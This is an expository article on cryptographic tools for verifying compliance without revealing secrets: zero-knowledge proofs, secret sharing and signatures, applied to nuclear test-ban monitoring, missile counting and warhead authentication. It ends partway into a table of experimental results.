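# Cryptography for verifying dangerous activity without exposing private data

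## The problem and the cryptographic tools

Governments, companies and individuals often have to show that they are not doing something dangerous. A state that has signed an arms treaty has to give its rivals some evidence that it is keeping to the limits. A chemical company has to satisfy a regulator that its stocks are safe, and a laboratory that orders synthetic DNA has to satisfy the supplier that the sequence is harmless. An inspector could check these claims by reading the records, but the same records usually contain other information, such as weapon designs, customer lists or unpublished research, that their owner has a right (and for weapon designs, probably a duty) to keep secret.

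Cryptography offers alternatives to full disclosure and to taking the owner's word. Since the 1980s, researchers have designed protocols (fixed sequences of messages and computations) that let a party prove one fact about secret data while revealing little or nothing else. The party that makes a claim about its secret data is the *prover*, and the party that needs convincing is the *verifier*. Neither has much reason to trust the other, because the prover may want to hide a violation and the verifier may want to use the inspection to spy. A useful protocol therefore has to withstand cheating by either party.

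### Proving and searching

The word "verification" covers two tasks that are worth keeping apart, because they need different tools and raise different objections.

Proving compliance concerns the prover's own data, so only the prover's secrets are at stake. A company that shows a regulator that its stock is below a limit knows what it holds and exactly what it is claiming, and it takes part in the procedure. If the proof fails because of a clerical error, the company can find the error and try again.

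Searching involves other people's data. A police force that looks for a suspicious pattern of payments across five banks' records does not know beforehand where the pattern is or whether it exists. The banks' customers have made no claim to anyone, usually do not know about the search, and in nearly every case have nothing to do with the matter. The list of things to search for may also be secret, so the customers have to trust whoever wrote it. A mistake may lead to someone being wrongly investigated.

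Zero-knowledge proofs, described below, are mainly tools for proving. Searching relies more on secure multi-party computation and on private set intersection, a protocol that reveals which entries two lists share and hides the rest. These pairings are not strict, since several firms can, for example, use multi-party computation to prove something about their combined stocks.

### Hashes, commitments and signatures

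Most of these protocols rest on a few simple components. A *hash function* turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a string that looks unrelated. With a good hash function, nobody knows a feasible way to find two files with the same hash, or to recover an unknown file from its hash. So if a company publishes a document's hash and later replaces the document, anyone who hashes the new version can detect the change.

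A hash alone does little to hide a value when there are few possibilities. If a company publishes the hash of its stock in whole tonnes, and everyone knows that the figure lies between 0 and 1,000, then anyone can hash all 1,001 candidates and find the match. The company can prevent this by attaching a long random string to the figure before hashing it. If *x* is the figure, *r* the random string and *H* the hash function, the company publishes *c* = *H*(*x*, *r*). This is a *commitment*, a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. To open the commitment later, the company discloses *x* and *r*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*.

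A *Merkle tree*, which Ralph Merkle invented in the late 1970s, extends this to large collections of records. If the company has eight records, it hashes each one, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs, going from eight hashes to four, then two, then a single hash called the *root*. Publishing the root commits the company to all eight records at once. If the regulator later asks for record 3, the company shows it along with the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. The regulator can then recompute the root and compare it with the published one. The other seven records stay hidden, as long as each was hashed with its own random string. Even for a tree of a million records, each check needs only 20 such hashes.

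A *digital signature* shows who vouches for a piece of data, which a commitment does not. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public key. Only the private key can produce a valid signature on a file, but anyone with the public key can check it, and any change to the file makes the signature invalid. If a set of industrial scales had a private key sealed inside, it could sign every reading, and the company could not alter a reading on its way to the regulator without invalidating the signature. But the signature would not show that the right drum was on the scales.

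### Zero-knowledge proofs

These components let a company commit to records that it can't later change, but someone eventually has to check those records, and opening the commitments would expose the private data. A zero-knowledge proof lets the company prove a fact about the committed data without opening the commitments.

The idea dates from 1985. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, gave the full version, in which a proof is a conversation between prover and verifier, and both may toss coins. Such a proof has to meet these conditions:

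- **Completeness.** If the statement is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts, except perhaps with a tiny probability.
- **Soundness.** If the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with a tiny probability, whatever the prover does.
- **Zero knowledge.** Whatever the verifier sees during the conversation, it could have produced by itself with a modest amount of computing, given only that the statement is true.

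Soundness here is probabilistic, unlike in a conventional mathematical proof. In exchange, the verifier has to trust only its own coin tosses. As Goldwasser and colleagues point out, it need not trust the prover or know what program the prover is running.

Under the zero-knowledge condition, the verifier could have produced the whole transcript by itself, so it learns nothing from it. The condition also has to cover verifiers that break the rules, as an example from the same paper shows. A number *y* is a square modulo *x* if some whole number squared leaves the same remainder as *y* when divided by *x*. The prover claims that *y* is not a square. For each of *n* messages, the verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send a random square or a random square multiplied by *y*, and the prover has to identify which it received. If *y* were a square, the two kinds of message would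 look the same, and the prover would have only a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of guessing them all correctly. The procedure is therefore sound, and an honest verifier learns nothing from the replies because it already knew the answers. But a dishonest verifier could send the number 42 instead and find out whether 42 is a square modulo *x*, which it may have had no way to compute. Because this simple version may leak information, Goldwasser and colleagues had to design a more careful one.

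The best-known example of a zero-knowledge proof comes from *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, which Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson first presented in 1986 and published in full in 1991. The example concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines (*edges*) between some of them. A graph is three-colourable if its points can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two points of the same colour. Such a colouring may be very hard to find for a large graph, but it is easy to check.

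To make this concrete, suppose that a company keeps its chemicals in three warehouses. A public list names ten pairs of chemicals that react dangerously and must never share a building. The company claims to have an arrangement that separates all ten pairs, but it does not want to disclose which chemical is where, perhaps for fear of theft. The chemicals are the points of the graph, the ten forbidden pairs are the edges, and the warehouses are the colours. The company and the regulator then repeat the following round many times:

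1. The company assigns the three colour names to the three warehouses at random. It writes each chemical's colour on a slip, locks each slip in a separate box labelled with the chemical's name, and hands over the boxes without the keys.
2. The regulator picks one of the ten forbidden pairs at random.
3. The company hands over the keys to those two boxes.
4. The regulator opens them and checks that the slips show two different colours from the permitted three.

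On a computer, commitments replace the boxes. Goldreich and colleagues used encryptions that have only one possible decryption, so the prover cannot change a colour after hearing the question.

If the company is lying and no safe arrangement exists, at least one forbidden pair must fail the check, however the company fills the boxes. On a graph with *E* edges, the regulator picks a failing pair with probability at least 1/*E*, so the company passes one round with probability at most 1 − 1/*E*, and *k* rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/*E*)ᵏ. With 10 edges and 100 rounds, this is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. After 200 rounds, it is below one in a billion.

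In each round the regulator sees two different colours, chosen at random. The company reassigns the colour names every time, so the regulator cannot combine the rounds into a map of the warehouses. The formal argument uses a *simulator*, a program that fakes the transcript without knowing any valid arrangement. It guesses which pair the regulator will ask about, puts two different colours in those boxes and junk in the rest, and discards the attempt if the guess is wrong. After about *E* attempts per round, it has a transcript that no efficient test can distinguish from a real one. The regulator therefore cannot use its transcript to convince anyone else, since it might have faked it. The real exchange is convincing because the company has to lock the boxes before it hears which pair the regulator wants to open.

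The colouring example matters because three-colouring is NP-complete. NP is the class of statements that have a *witness*, a piece of evidence that a computer can check quickly, and one can translate any such statement into a graph that is three-colourable exactly when the statement is true. The translation also turns the witness into a colouring, so a prover that has the witness needs no unusual computing power. Goldreich and colleagues concluded that, if secure encryption exists, every NP statement has a zero-knowledge proof. Earlier zero-knowledge proofs had all concerned special problems in number theory. Blum's *How to Prove a Theorem So No One Else Can Claim It* (1987) explains that the prover breaks the proof into pieces, and that the verifier can tell from any single piece whether the prover constructed that piece properly.

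This is a very strong result for verification. "None of the records under this Merkle root shows more than 50 tonnes" is an NP statement, with the records as the witness. "This program, run on the data in this commitment, gives the answer *yes*" is also an NP statement, as long as the program finishes in a reasonable time.

If the translation produces a graph with a million edges, the formula above requires roughly ten million rounds to reach the same 0.00003, and in every round the prover has to make a fresh commitment for every point. Later designs avoid this. A *SNARK* (succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge) is a short proof that needs no back-and-forth and is quick to check, however long the computation it covers. A SNARK that is also zero-knowledge is called a zk-SNARK, but people commonly use the shorter name for both, and here "SNARK" means the zero-knowledge kind.

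In the name, "succinct" refers to the size of the proof, which is a few hundred bytes in the most compact designs. "Non-interactive" means that the prover sends a single message that anybody can check. Designers commonly remove the back-and-forth by replacing the verifier's random question with a hash of the prover's own commitments. The prover cannot predict this hash before making the commitments, but a cheating prover can now make many attempts in private. An error of 0.00003 is therefore no longer small enough, and designers aim for one many orders of magnitude smaller. An "argument" is a proof whose soundness holds only against provers with limited computing power. "Of knowledge" means that the prover must have the witness, whereas an ordinary proof might only show that one exists.

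With SNARKs, checking a computation takes little work, but producing the proof takes far more work than running the computation itself. Some designs also need a one-time setup with secret random numbers that somebody must afterwards destroy, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. Two rival states would have to think hard about who performs that step. *Don't Trust When You Can Verify*, a Wilson Center primer for policymakers that is openly enthusiastic about blockchains, attributes the move from theory into practice to cheaper computing and the demand that blockchains created.

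### Computing on data that nobody shows

A zero-knowledge proof works when one party holds all the relevant data, but often no single party does. *Protocols for Secure Computations* (Yao, 1982) posed the problem with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without disclosing anything else about their wealth. In the general version, *m* people each have a private number and want to compute some function of all the numbers while learning only the result. Yao showed that this is possible, and suggested secret voting and private database queries as applications. *How to Play Any Mental Game* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1987) then gave a general method for building protocols that do this for any number of players without leaking partial information, provided that a majority of the players are honest. The field is now called *secure multi-party computation*.

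Cryptographers define security by comparison with an imaginary, perfectly trustworthy referee who collects everyone's data, computes the result, announces it and forgets the rest. A protocol is secure if its participants learn no more from it than they would have learned from the referee.

Many protocols do this by *secret sharing*, which splits a number into random-looking pieces. For example, suppose three firms hold 310, 275 and 190 tonnes of a controlled chemical. They are allowed to hold at most 800 tonnes in total, and none wants its competitors to know its stock. They agree to do arithmetic modulo 1000, keeping only the last three digits of any sum. Firm A, which holds 310 tonnes, picks two random numbers, 482 and 907, and calculates that the third must be 921, since 482 + 907 + 921 = 2310. It keeps 482 and sends 907 to firm B and 921 to firm C. The other two firms split their figures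 in the same way.

| | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C | Sum modulo 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A's stock | 482 | 907 | 921 | 310 |
| Firm B's stock | 136 | 650 | 489 | 275 |
| Firm C's stock | 744 | 58 | 388 | 190 |
| Total modulo 1000 | 362 | 615 | 798 | 775 |

Each firm adds up the shares in its own column and announces the total. The three totals, 362, 615 and 798, add up to 1775, which is 775 modulo 1000. The firms are under the cap. Firm B has seen the share 907, but this tells it nothing about firm A's stock, because for every possible stock there is a third share that would make the sum come out right. (The modulus does have to be larger than any total that could occur. If the firms really held 1,050 tonnes between them, the protocol would report 50, so a real system would use a much larger number than 1000.)

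This protects each firm against the others acting alone. But if A and B share their figures, they can subtract their own stocks from the total to find C's (775 − 310 − 275 = 190). No better protocol would help, because the leak comes from the answer itself, and the imaginary referee would have leaked just as much. Yao's definition allows colluding parties to infer whatever follows from their own inputs and the result, but nothing more. The *UN Handbook on Privacy-Preserving Computation Techniques* (2023), a guide for statistical offices, distinguishes *input privacy*, which concerns what leaks during the computation, from *output privacy*, which concerns what people can work out from the published result.

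Instead of announcing their column totals, the firms can reveal less by entering them into a further protocol that compares the hidden sum with 800 and outputs only "under the cap" or "over the cap". If the output is "under the cap", A and B learn that C holds at most 215 tonnes, but not the exact figure. Repeated runs with different inputs could narrow the range, so the firms would also have to agree on how often to run the computation.

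Firms can add shared numbers by each working on its own shares, but to compare or multiply them they must exchange further messages. The United Nations handbook, whose text dates from around 2018, reports slowdowns of up to 10,000 times relative to ordinary computation for database queries and statistical analysis, and the amount of communication alone predicted the running time fairly well. Those figures are old, but complicated functions still take more time and communication than sums.

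The chemical example also assumes that the firms follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. Cryptographers call such participants *semi-honest*. A *malicious* participant may send false messages to disrupt the result or extract information. To guard against this, the parties can combine the two main tools by attaching to each message a zero-knowledge proof that the sender computed it according to the rules, from inputs it committed to at the start. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson saw this as one of the main uses of their result on NP statements. Even so, if most of the parties are dishonest, no protocol can guarantee in general that the honest ones will receive an answer.

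Homomorphic encryption lets one party compute on encrypted data without the key. Whoever holds the key can then decrypt the result and get the same answer the computation would have given on the unencrypted data. Schemes that allow only addition or only multiplication have existed since the 1970s. In 2009 Craig Gentry described the first scheme that allows both, which in principle is enough for any computation.

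### What no protocol supplies by itself

None of these guarantees ensures that the data entered is true. If firm C holds 290 tonnes and enters 190, the true total is 875, but the protocol still reports 775. Yao wrote from the beginning that a protocol cannot stop a participant from behaving as though it had a different number, and can at most ensure that this is the only way to cheat. The warehouse proof has the same gap. It shows that the company knows a safe arrangement, but the regulator has to check separately that the drums are actually arranged that way. This is the problem of *input authenticity*. Signed readings from tamper-resistant instruments help, as do surprise visits that compare a few randomly chosen records with the physical stock, but the assurance is only as good as the instruments and the inspectors. The problem is large enough to be a separate subject, and the United Nations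 handbook leaves data integrity and signatures out of its scope.

Another problem is *undeclared activity*. The sum omits a fourth firm that nobody knew about, and the Merkle root doesn't cover a second set of books. A zero-knowledge proof can show that every record in a committed collection satisfies some rule, but not that the collection is complete, because that depends on facts outside it. Finding a hidden site takes other means, such as satellite images, customs data, informants or a physical bottleneck that all such activity has to pass through. Without such means, even a scheme with perfect proofs might do harm if people thought the proofs covered more than they do.

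The last gap concerns what exactly a program should test. It is easy to test that a stock is at most 800 tonnes, but hard to test that none of it is intended for weapons, because the inventory doesn't record intention. The 800-tonne cap is a stand-in for a worry that is much harder to put into code. Danezis, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2014), in a report for the European Union's network security agency, met a version of this difficulty when they tried to turn data-protection law into engineering requirements, because the legal sources often leave the principles underspecified. Treaties and safety rules are unlikely to be much more precise. Someone has to choose a definition precise enough to run. If it is too narrow, dangerous activity will pass with a valid proof, and if it is too broad, harmless people will fail. The protocol will enforce whichever definition it is given, so the parties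 have to agree on one before the cryptography starts.

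## Authenticating treaty data without hiding it, 1977 to the 1990s

In 1977 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Underground explosions send waves through the earth, as earthquakes do, so seismometers are the obvious way to check such a ban. But distant instruments easily miss small explosions. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) put the necessary spacing between stations at 100 to 1,000 kilometres, so a network watching a country as large as the Soviet Union needs stations inside its borders. Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, had already built an unattended station for this purpose in under 18 months in the late 1970s.

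The talks stopped in 1980. In *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, the seismologists Sykes and Evernden (1982) wrote that the main obstacle was the American and British contention that nobody could verify compliance. They rejected this and argued that a seismic network could detect even small clandestine tests.

Even a very sensitive seismic station is of little use if nobody can trust its data. The station would stand unattended on the territory of the state being inspected (the *host*), which would also relay its messages to the inspecting state (the *monitor*). The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, observes that countries usually assume others would cheat if they were confident of escaping detection. The monitor therefore has to consider that the host might replace the record of an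 explosion with one that shows only background motion. The host, in turn, worries that a sealed instrument from a rival power might transmit more than ground motion. In the terms used earlier, the host is the prover and the monitor is the verifier, but here the verifier may supply some of the prover's equipment.

### Why a shared key fails

A common military method of authenticating messages was to add prearranged information to each one and encrypt the whole. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros. The sender encrypts all 64 bits as one block, so changing any part of the ciphertext scrambles the whole decrypted block. The receiver decrypts it and accepts the message only if the last 16 bits are zeros. Only 2⁴⁸ of the 2⁶⁴ possible ciphertexts pass this test, so a forger without the key who sends a random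 ciphertext succeeds with probability 2⁴⁸/2⁶⁴, or 1 in 65,536.

This would satisfy the monitor, but the host would see only what look like 64 random bits. The host could ask for the key, but a conventional cipher uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, so a host that can read the messages can also forge them, and the monitor could not detect the forgeries. One compromise was to give the host the key to each message immediately after it was sent. The host would then learn what had left the country, but too late to stop it. Simmons, who led Sandia's cryptographic work, thought this might be an unacceptable risk for a long message.

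Another option is to leave the data unencrypted and attach a short tag, computed from the data and a secret key. Sandia developed a version of this for surveillance equipment, using memory chips filled with random authentication numbers. Johnson (1989) explains in *Data Transmission Authentication Techniques for Use in Unattended Surveillance Systems* that the method was attractive because the data could travel "in the clear". But with a shared key, anyone who can check a tag, including the monitor, can also compute one for a false reading. If the monitor produced a correctly tagged record of an explosion, the host could claim that the monitor had made it up, and a third country could not tell who was right.

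### Authentication without secrecy

Public-key cryptography, which became public in 1976, separates the ability to read from the ability to write. Simmons's scheme for the test-ban station works like this:

1. The station encrypts each reading, together with the prearranged bits, using a secret key.
2. The host, which has held the matching decryption key from the start, decrypts the message. If it finds what it expected and nothing else, it forwards the ciphertext.
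3. The monitor decrypts the ciphertext with the same key and checks the prearranged bits.

Knowing the decryption key does not help anyone work out the encryption key, so the host can read every message but can only forge one by guessing. Simmons called this "message authentication without secrecy", and it is an early form of the digital signature. In 1990, Omura's *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* listed test-ban detectors and counterfeit-proof currency among the uses of signatures.

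Signatures also suited the amount of data, which Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* puts at around 10⁸ bits a day from the seismic sensors, or nearly 1,200 bits a second. Tags that use each key only once would have used up secret numbers at a corresponding rate. The designers instead chose RSA, the best-known public-key scheme.

If an official in either government had ever held the secret key, that government could later disown an embarrassing message by saying the official had defected with the key. According to Anderson's chapter, the station therefore had to generate its own key after both sides had sealed the package, so that no person would ever know it.

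Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, went further by linking two or more authentication channels so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. An undetectable forgery would then require all the parties to collude, including the one it was meant to deceive. No party could later undermine the data on its own, and an outside arbiter could verify that the data were authentic. After nearly two decades of work, Simmons considered this a complete technical solution. That claim depends on the paper's opening assumption that a suitable measuring system exists and that the only way to cheat is to manipulate its data.

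### What the mathematics left to steel and concrete

A valid signature on seismic readings is worthless if somebody has disturbed the seismometer. The designers planned to put the seismometers in a steel tube, lower it into a borehole and fill the hole with concrete. Anyone who tried to reach the seismometers would shake the ground, and the instruments would very probably detect it. The designers also planned unannounced inspections as a backup.

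Neither side could accept a device built by the other without checking it for hidden functions. Sandia's engineers considered procedures known as *cut and choose*, in which one side builds several identical devices and the other picks some of them to take apart. If the builder makes ten, the other side might dismantle nine. Assuming the inspectors would recognise an alteration, a builder that doctors one device has a 1 in 10 chance of escaping detection, and a builder that doctors two or more is certain to be caught. As with the locked boxes in the warehouse proof, the builder has to commit itself before it learns what the other side will open.

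Later monitoring devices combine the two kinds of protection more closely. Brotz (2019), in *CoCIM Data Authentication*, describes a Sandia design that signs all data at the source and numbers the messages in sequence so that missing or repeated ones can be detected. The device's enclosure destroys the private key if it detects tampering. The same conflict between host and monitor arises in warhead monitoring, for which *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* proposes combining secret-key and public-key methods.

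Even authentic data from an undisturbed instrument need interpreting, and a signature scheme cannot settle an argument over what they mean. One theory predicted that an explosion would produce a stronger high-frequency signal than an earthquake of similar size, making the two easier to tell apart. Sandia National Laboratories tested this with a seismometer at Nelson, Nevada, comparing an explosion at the Nevada Test Site with an earthquake about 20 kilometres away. The result was the opposite. Above 20 hertz, only the earthquake stood out from the background, and Sandia could not explain why.

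### Counting missiles in a field of silos

In 1978 the United States considered a scheme, which the press called the missile shell game, to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles were in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons 1998, *The history of subliminal channels*). The Americans feared that a surprise attack would destroy their whole force of these intercontinental missiles on the ground. According to Anderson, giant trucks were to move 100 missiles at random among the silos, and observers would be unable to tell a loaded truck from an empty one. The Soviet Union would have had to attack all 1,000 silos to be sure of hitting the 100 missiles.

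Moscow would want evidence that there were only 100 missiles, so each silo was to have a sealed package containing a sensor and a cryptographic module made by the Soviets. The package would sign a single bit, for "missile" or "no missile", and send it to Moscow through an American facility. If more than 100 packages reported a missile, the United States would be in breach.

The Soviet Union needed signatures that it could verify and the United States could not forge. Otherwise, the Americans could have reported full silos as empty. The United States needed to know that each message contained only the one bit indicating whether a silo was full. The packages met the Soviet requirement. While examining the scheme, Simmons discovered that its digital signatures could carry information that the host could not detect. He called this a *subliminal channel*.

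Ten bits hidden alongside a "missile" report would have been enough to identify one silo in the field of 1,000, because ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities. According to Simmons, the earliest hidden channels could carry only a couple of bits, but even two bits would have narrowed a missile's location from 1,000 silos to about 250. By 1998, the most popular kinds of signatures had room for a couple of hundred hidden bits.

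A prover, or any device that reports on its behalf, must therefore have no free choices in what it sends. If each message has exactly one valid signature, the signature depends only on the message. Where hidden content would be unacceptable, Anderson's chapter recommends a fully deterministic signature scheme such as RSA over one that uses a fresh random number for every signature. The same applies to the length and timing of messages, if the device can vary them.

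This rule is hard to apply to commitments and zero-knowledge proofs, which hide data only because the prover makes random choices. Those choices pose little risk when a state runs its own software on its own computers, since it doesn't want to leak its secrets to the verifier. The risk of a leak is greatest when the verifier has built or influenced the equipment, as the Soviet Union would have done here.

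It is hard to say how much of the missile story is accurate, because most of it comes from Simmons, and Anderson's version relies on him too. Klaus Schmeh, who writes about the history of codes, raised several doubts in a 2018 post on ScienceBlogs. Simmons wrote his account some 20 years after the events, and it includes illustrations based on old notes that he could no longer follow. Schmeh ties the scheme to SALT II, a 1979 arms treaty, but one of his readers objected that SALT II did not require any cut in Minuteman missiles. Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the MX, another American missile of the period.

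Schmeh also reports, second-hand, that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, thought the hidden channel was possible in theory but easy to prevent in practice. This objection is weaker than it may seem. A designer can follow the rule against free choices fairly easily once somebody has pointed out the danger, but in Schmeh's account the experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia. The mathematical finding does not depend on this history. In his 1985 paper, Simmons showed hidden channels in two published signature schemes, each able to carry as much secret content as open content. Another mathematician broke one scheme within a week of the talk, making it useless for signatures of any kind, but the other remained.

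The United States never used the counting scheme, and Simmons gave its cost as the reason. Anderson describes a cruder method in a later missile treaty, under which the Soviet side could name 20 silos and have them uncapped for its satellites to photograph. This method needs no cryptography, but a single check of 20 silos gives only a rough estimate of the total. With 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, a random sample of 20 would contain two missiles on average, but four or more about 13% of the time. If the United States had secretly kept 200 missiles, the sample would still contain two or fewer about one time in five. A signed report from every silo would have given an exact count, provided that the silos, sensors and packages were all genuine.

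### Signed data in the test-ban network

Negotiators returned to a total test ban in the 1990s, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. Its International Monitoring System is a worldwide network of stations that send data to an International Data Centre and to national centres. A shared key would not have worked with so many recipients, because every government able to check the data could also have forged them. The Sandia paper *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* therefore recommended public-key authentication at all critical stations. An early security review, *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, recommended it for commands sent to the stations as well, because someone who can send a station false instructions may not need to forge its data.

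Sandia had already built the electronics. *Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a module that signs both data and commands. In *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999), engineers applied the idea to stations that sample the air for radioactive particles. They signed a station's messages, verified them at a data centre, and replaced the station's key pair by remote command. The treaty organisation's provisional secretariat must certify every station before accepting it, and *Certification of U.S. International Monitoring System Stations* (2000) lists data security among the requirements.

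Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network worked by then. The equipment stands in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that signals intrusions, and seismic and other waveform stations send the switch's state with their data. A security token generates the station's keys and signs each frame of data. A certificate authority receives the public key and issues a certificate confirming who owns it, which the data centres use to check the signatures. The International Data Centre does not use data with failed signatures to detect events. Stations must also authenticate every remote command, including requests to calibrate an instrument.

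Besides checking signatures, analysts watch each station's background noise for sudden changes and compare its signals with those from the rest of the network. A host that fed false ground motion into a properly signed channel would therefore have to make it match what other countries' instruments recorded. ECDSA, the signature standard in use in 2014, requires a fresh random number for every signature, so it does not meet the strict rule against free choices. That probably matters less here than it would have in the silos, because the monitoring stations' locations are not secret.

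## Checking that a warhead is genuine without measuring it, 2012 to 2025

The silo scheme would have counted missiles, and nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia have worked in much the same way, because inspectors can count the missiles, submarines and bombers that carry deployed strategic warheads. A warhead in storage has no carrier to count. If a treaty limited all warheads, a state might hand over dummies for dismantlement and keep the real weapons, so inspectors would need to know whether the object in a sealed container is a real warhead. Radiation measurements could establish this, but a measurement detailed enough to identify a warhead also reveals much of its design.

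### Information barriers

Since the 1990s, engineers have tried to solve this problem with an *information barrier*, a machine that measures the warhead, keeps the reading inside its electronics and shows the inspector only a green or red light. Some barriers check *attributes*, such as whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of plutonium. Others compare the object with a *template*, a detailed radiation fingerprint of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine.

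Verification usually relied on attributes. The Trilateral Initiative of 1996 to 2002, between Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, checked only for the presence of plutonium, a minimum mass and limits on the mix of isotopes. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012), Glaser, Barak and Goldston objected that once the parties set these thresholds, the host knows exactly which fakes will pass. A template check is harder to cheat, but the machine has to handle much more secret data.

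An information barrier acts as the imaginary referee in secure multi-party computation, so both sides have to trust it. The host needs to know that the barrier cannot leak information, and the inspector needs to know that its lights show the correct result. Philippe, Barak and Glaser, in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2015), report that people who work on barriers usually expect the host to supply them. The host can then trust the barrier fairly easily, but the inspector has to examine a rival's equipment on the rival's premises, perhaps with the rival's tools.

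*Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma* (Philippe, Glaser and colleagues, 2014) explains why this examination may fail. Some tampering with chips escapes every current test, and it may take effect only during the inspection. Cut and choose, the procedure that Sandia considered for its seismic stations, protects against a last-minute swap but not against a flaw in every copy. The inspector generally can't examine the machine again after the inspection, because it has held classified data. A joint British and Norwegian project showed that engineers can build strong barriers, but Philippe and colleagues doubt that any electronic barrier would satisfy parties that really distrust each other.

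Philippe, Barak and Glaser also considered having the inspector supply the machine. The host would run it inside an enclosure that blocks radio signals, commit to the result, then keep the machine and take it apart before releasing anything. A single pass or fail can carry very little hidden information, but over many inspections a rigged machine could gradually reveal the answer to some other question, much as the signatures in the silo scheme could have carried hidden bits.

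### Preloaded detectors

Glaser, Barak and Goldston wanted to avoid recording the secret at all. To illustrate their idea with marbles, suppose the host has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove that the numbers are equal without disclosing them. The host secretly puts 63 marbles in each of two buckets. The inspector decides which cup goes into which bucket, the host pours, and the inspector counts 100 marbles in each bucket. The total would be 100 whatever the secret number was, so the count doesn't reveal it.

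For a warhead, neutron radiographs take the place of the cups. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and an array of detectors behind it records how many get through at each point. Thicker or denser parts block more of them. The buckets are replaced by *bubble detectors*, which are tubes of gel containing tiny superheated droplets. A neutron with enough energy can turn a droplet into a visible bubble that stays in the gel. These detectors need no electronics, and the host can add bubbles in advance by exposing the detectors to neutrons.

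The 2012 design used random starting values and counters that wrapped around like a clock. The version with complements appeared in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier* (2013) and then in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). With one reference warhead and one item to test, it works as follows:

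1. The inspector picks a reference warhead, typically from a deployed missile. Both objects go into sealed containers.
2. The parties agree on a number *N*max, the count that a detector would record with nothing in the beam.
3. The inspector announces the orientation of the containers and the detector positions to measure.
4. The host, working alone, preloads two sets of detectors with the complement of the reference image. If *N*max is 1,000 and the warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 400 bubbles at some position, the detector for that position gets about 600. Opaque covers hide the bubbles.
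5. The inspector chooses which set to use with which object.
6. The host exposes both objects to the same dose of neutrons, while each side monitors the dose with its own equipment.
7. The parties count the bubbles. If the objects match, every detector shows about *N*max.

A host with a fake can prepare one set of detectors for the reference and the other for the fake. This works only if the inspector happens to match each set with the item it was prepared for, which has a probability of 1/2. If the host prepares both sets for the reference, the inspector always detects the fake. With fresh detectors and a fresh choice in each round, a cheating host has a 1/32 chance, or about 3%, of going undetected for five rounds. A failed attempt also leaves an image that may reveal part of the secret design, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

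Random fluctuations in neutron counts could leak information even if the average count were exactly right. The counts follow a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance (the square of the typical fluctuation) equals its mean. If the host placed exactly 600 bubbles in the detector from step 4, the total would average 1,000, but only the 400 bubbles from the warhead would fluctuate. Repeated totals would therefore scatter by about √400 = 20, rather than the roughly 32 expected of a Poisson count averaging 1,000. By measuring the scatter, the inspector could calculate the secret 400.

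The preload therefore has to fluctuate as well. If the host exposes the detector to a fixed dose of neutrons instead of aiming for an exact number of bubbles, the preload is a Poisson count with mean 600. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, here with mean and variance 1,000, so neither the average nor the scatter depends on the warhead. The inspector could have generated the same numbers on a computer, which is the test for zero knowledge described earlier.

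The noise also limits what the inspector can detect. With *N*max at 5,000, the noise has a standard deviation of about 71 bubbles, so a 5% change in the count at one position (250 bubbles) is about 3.5 standard deviations. With *N*max at 1,000, the same percentage change would be only 1.6 standard deviations. The inspector has to judge the whole set of counts, because in an array of 367 detectors at least one would deviate by 3.5 standard deviations by chance in about one inspection in seven.

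### Simulations and the Princeton experiment

In the 2013 paper, Glaser and colleagues simulated a case with 367 detectors and an *N*max of 1,000. The genuine object was the British Test Object, an unclassified set of nested shells that includes 7.75 kilograms of tungsten, and the fake had lead in place of the tungsten. They set the test to reject 5% of genuine objects, which the inspector would then retest. When the test used the average squared distance from *N*max, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99% of the time.

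Detecting smaller changes takes more neutrons. In a 2015 talk at Los Alamos with the same title as the *Nature* paper, Glaser and Goldston presented simulations from that paper with an *N*max of 5,000. One simulated the removal of 543 grams of tungsten (7% of the total) from a segment of the outer ring. These results support the design only as far as the computer models reproduce real detectors and beams.

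The first physical test used no nuclear material. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, arranged two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel under an aluminium hood, with seven bubble detectors behind them. They preloaded the detectors with the complement of one arrangement, then tested that arrangement and four altered ones. They exposed each arrangement ten times, which brought *N*max to 1,191.

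| Arrangement under the hood | Probability that a matching object would deviate at least this much |
|---|---|
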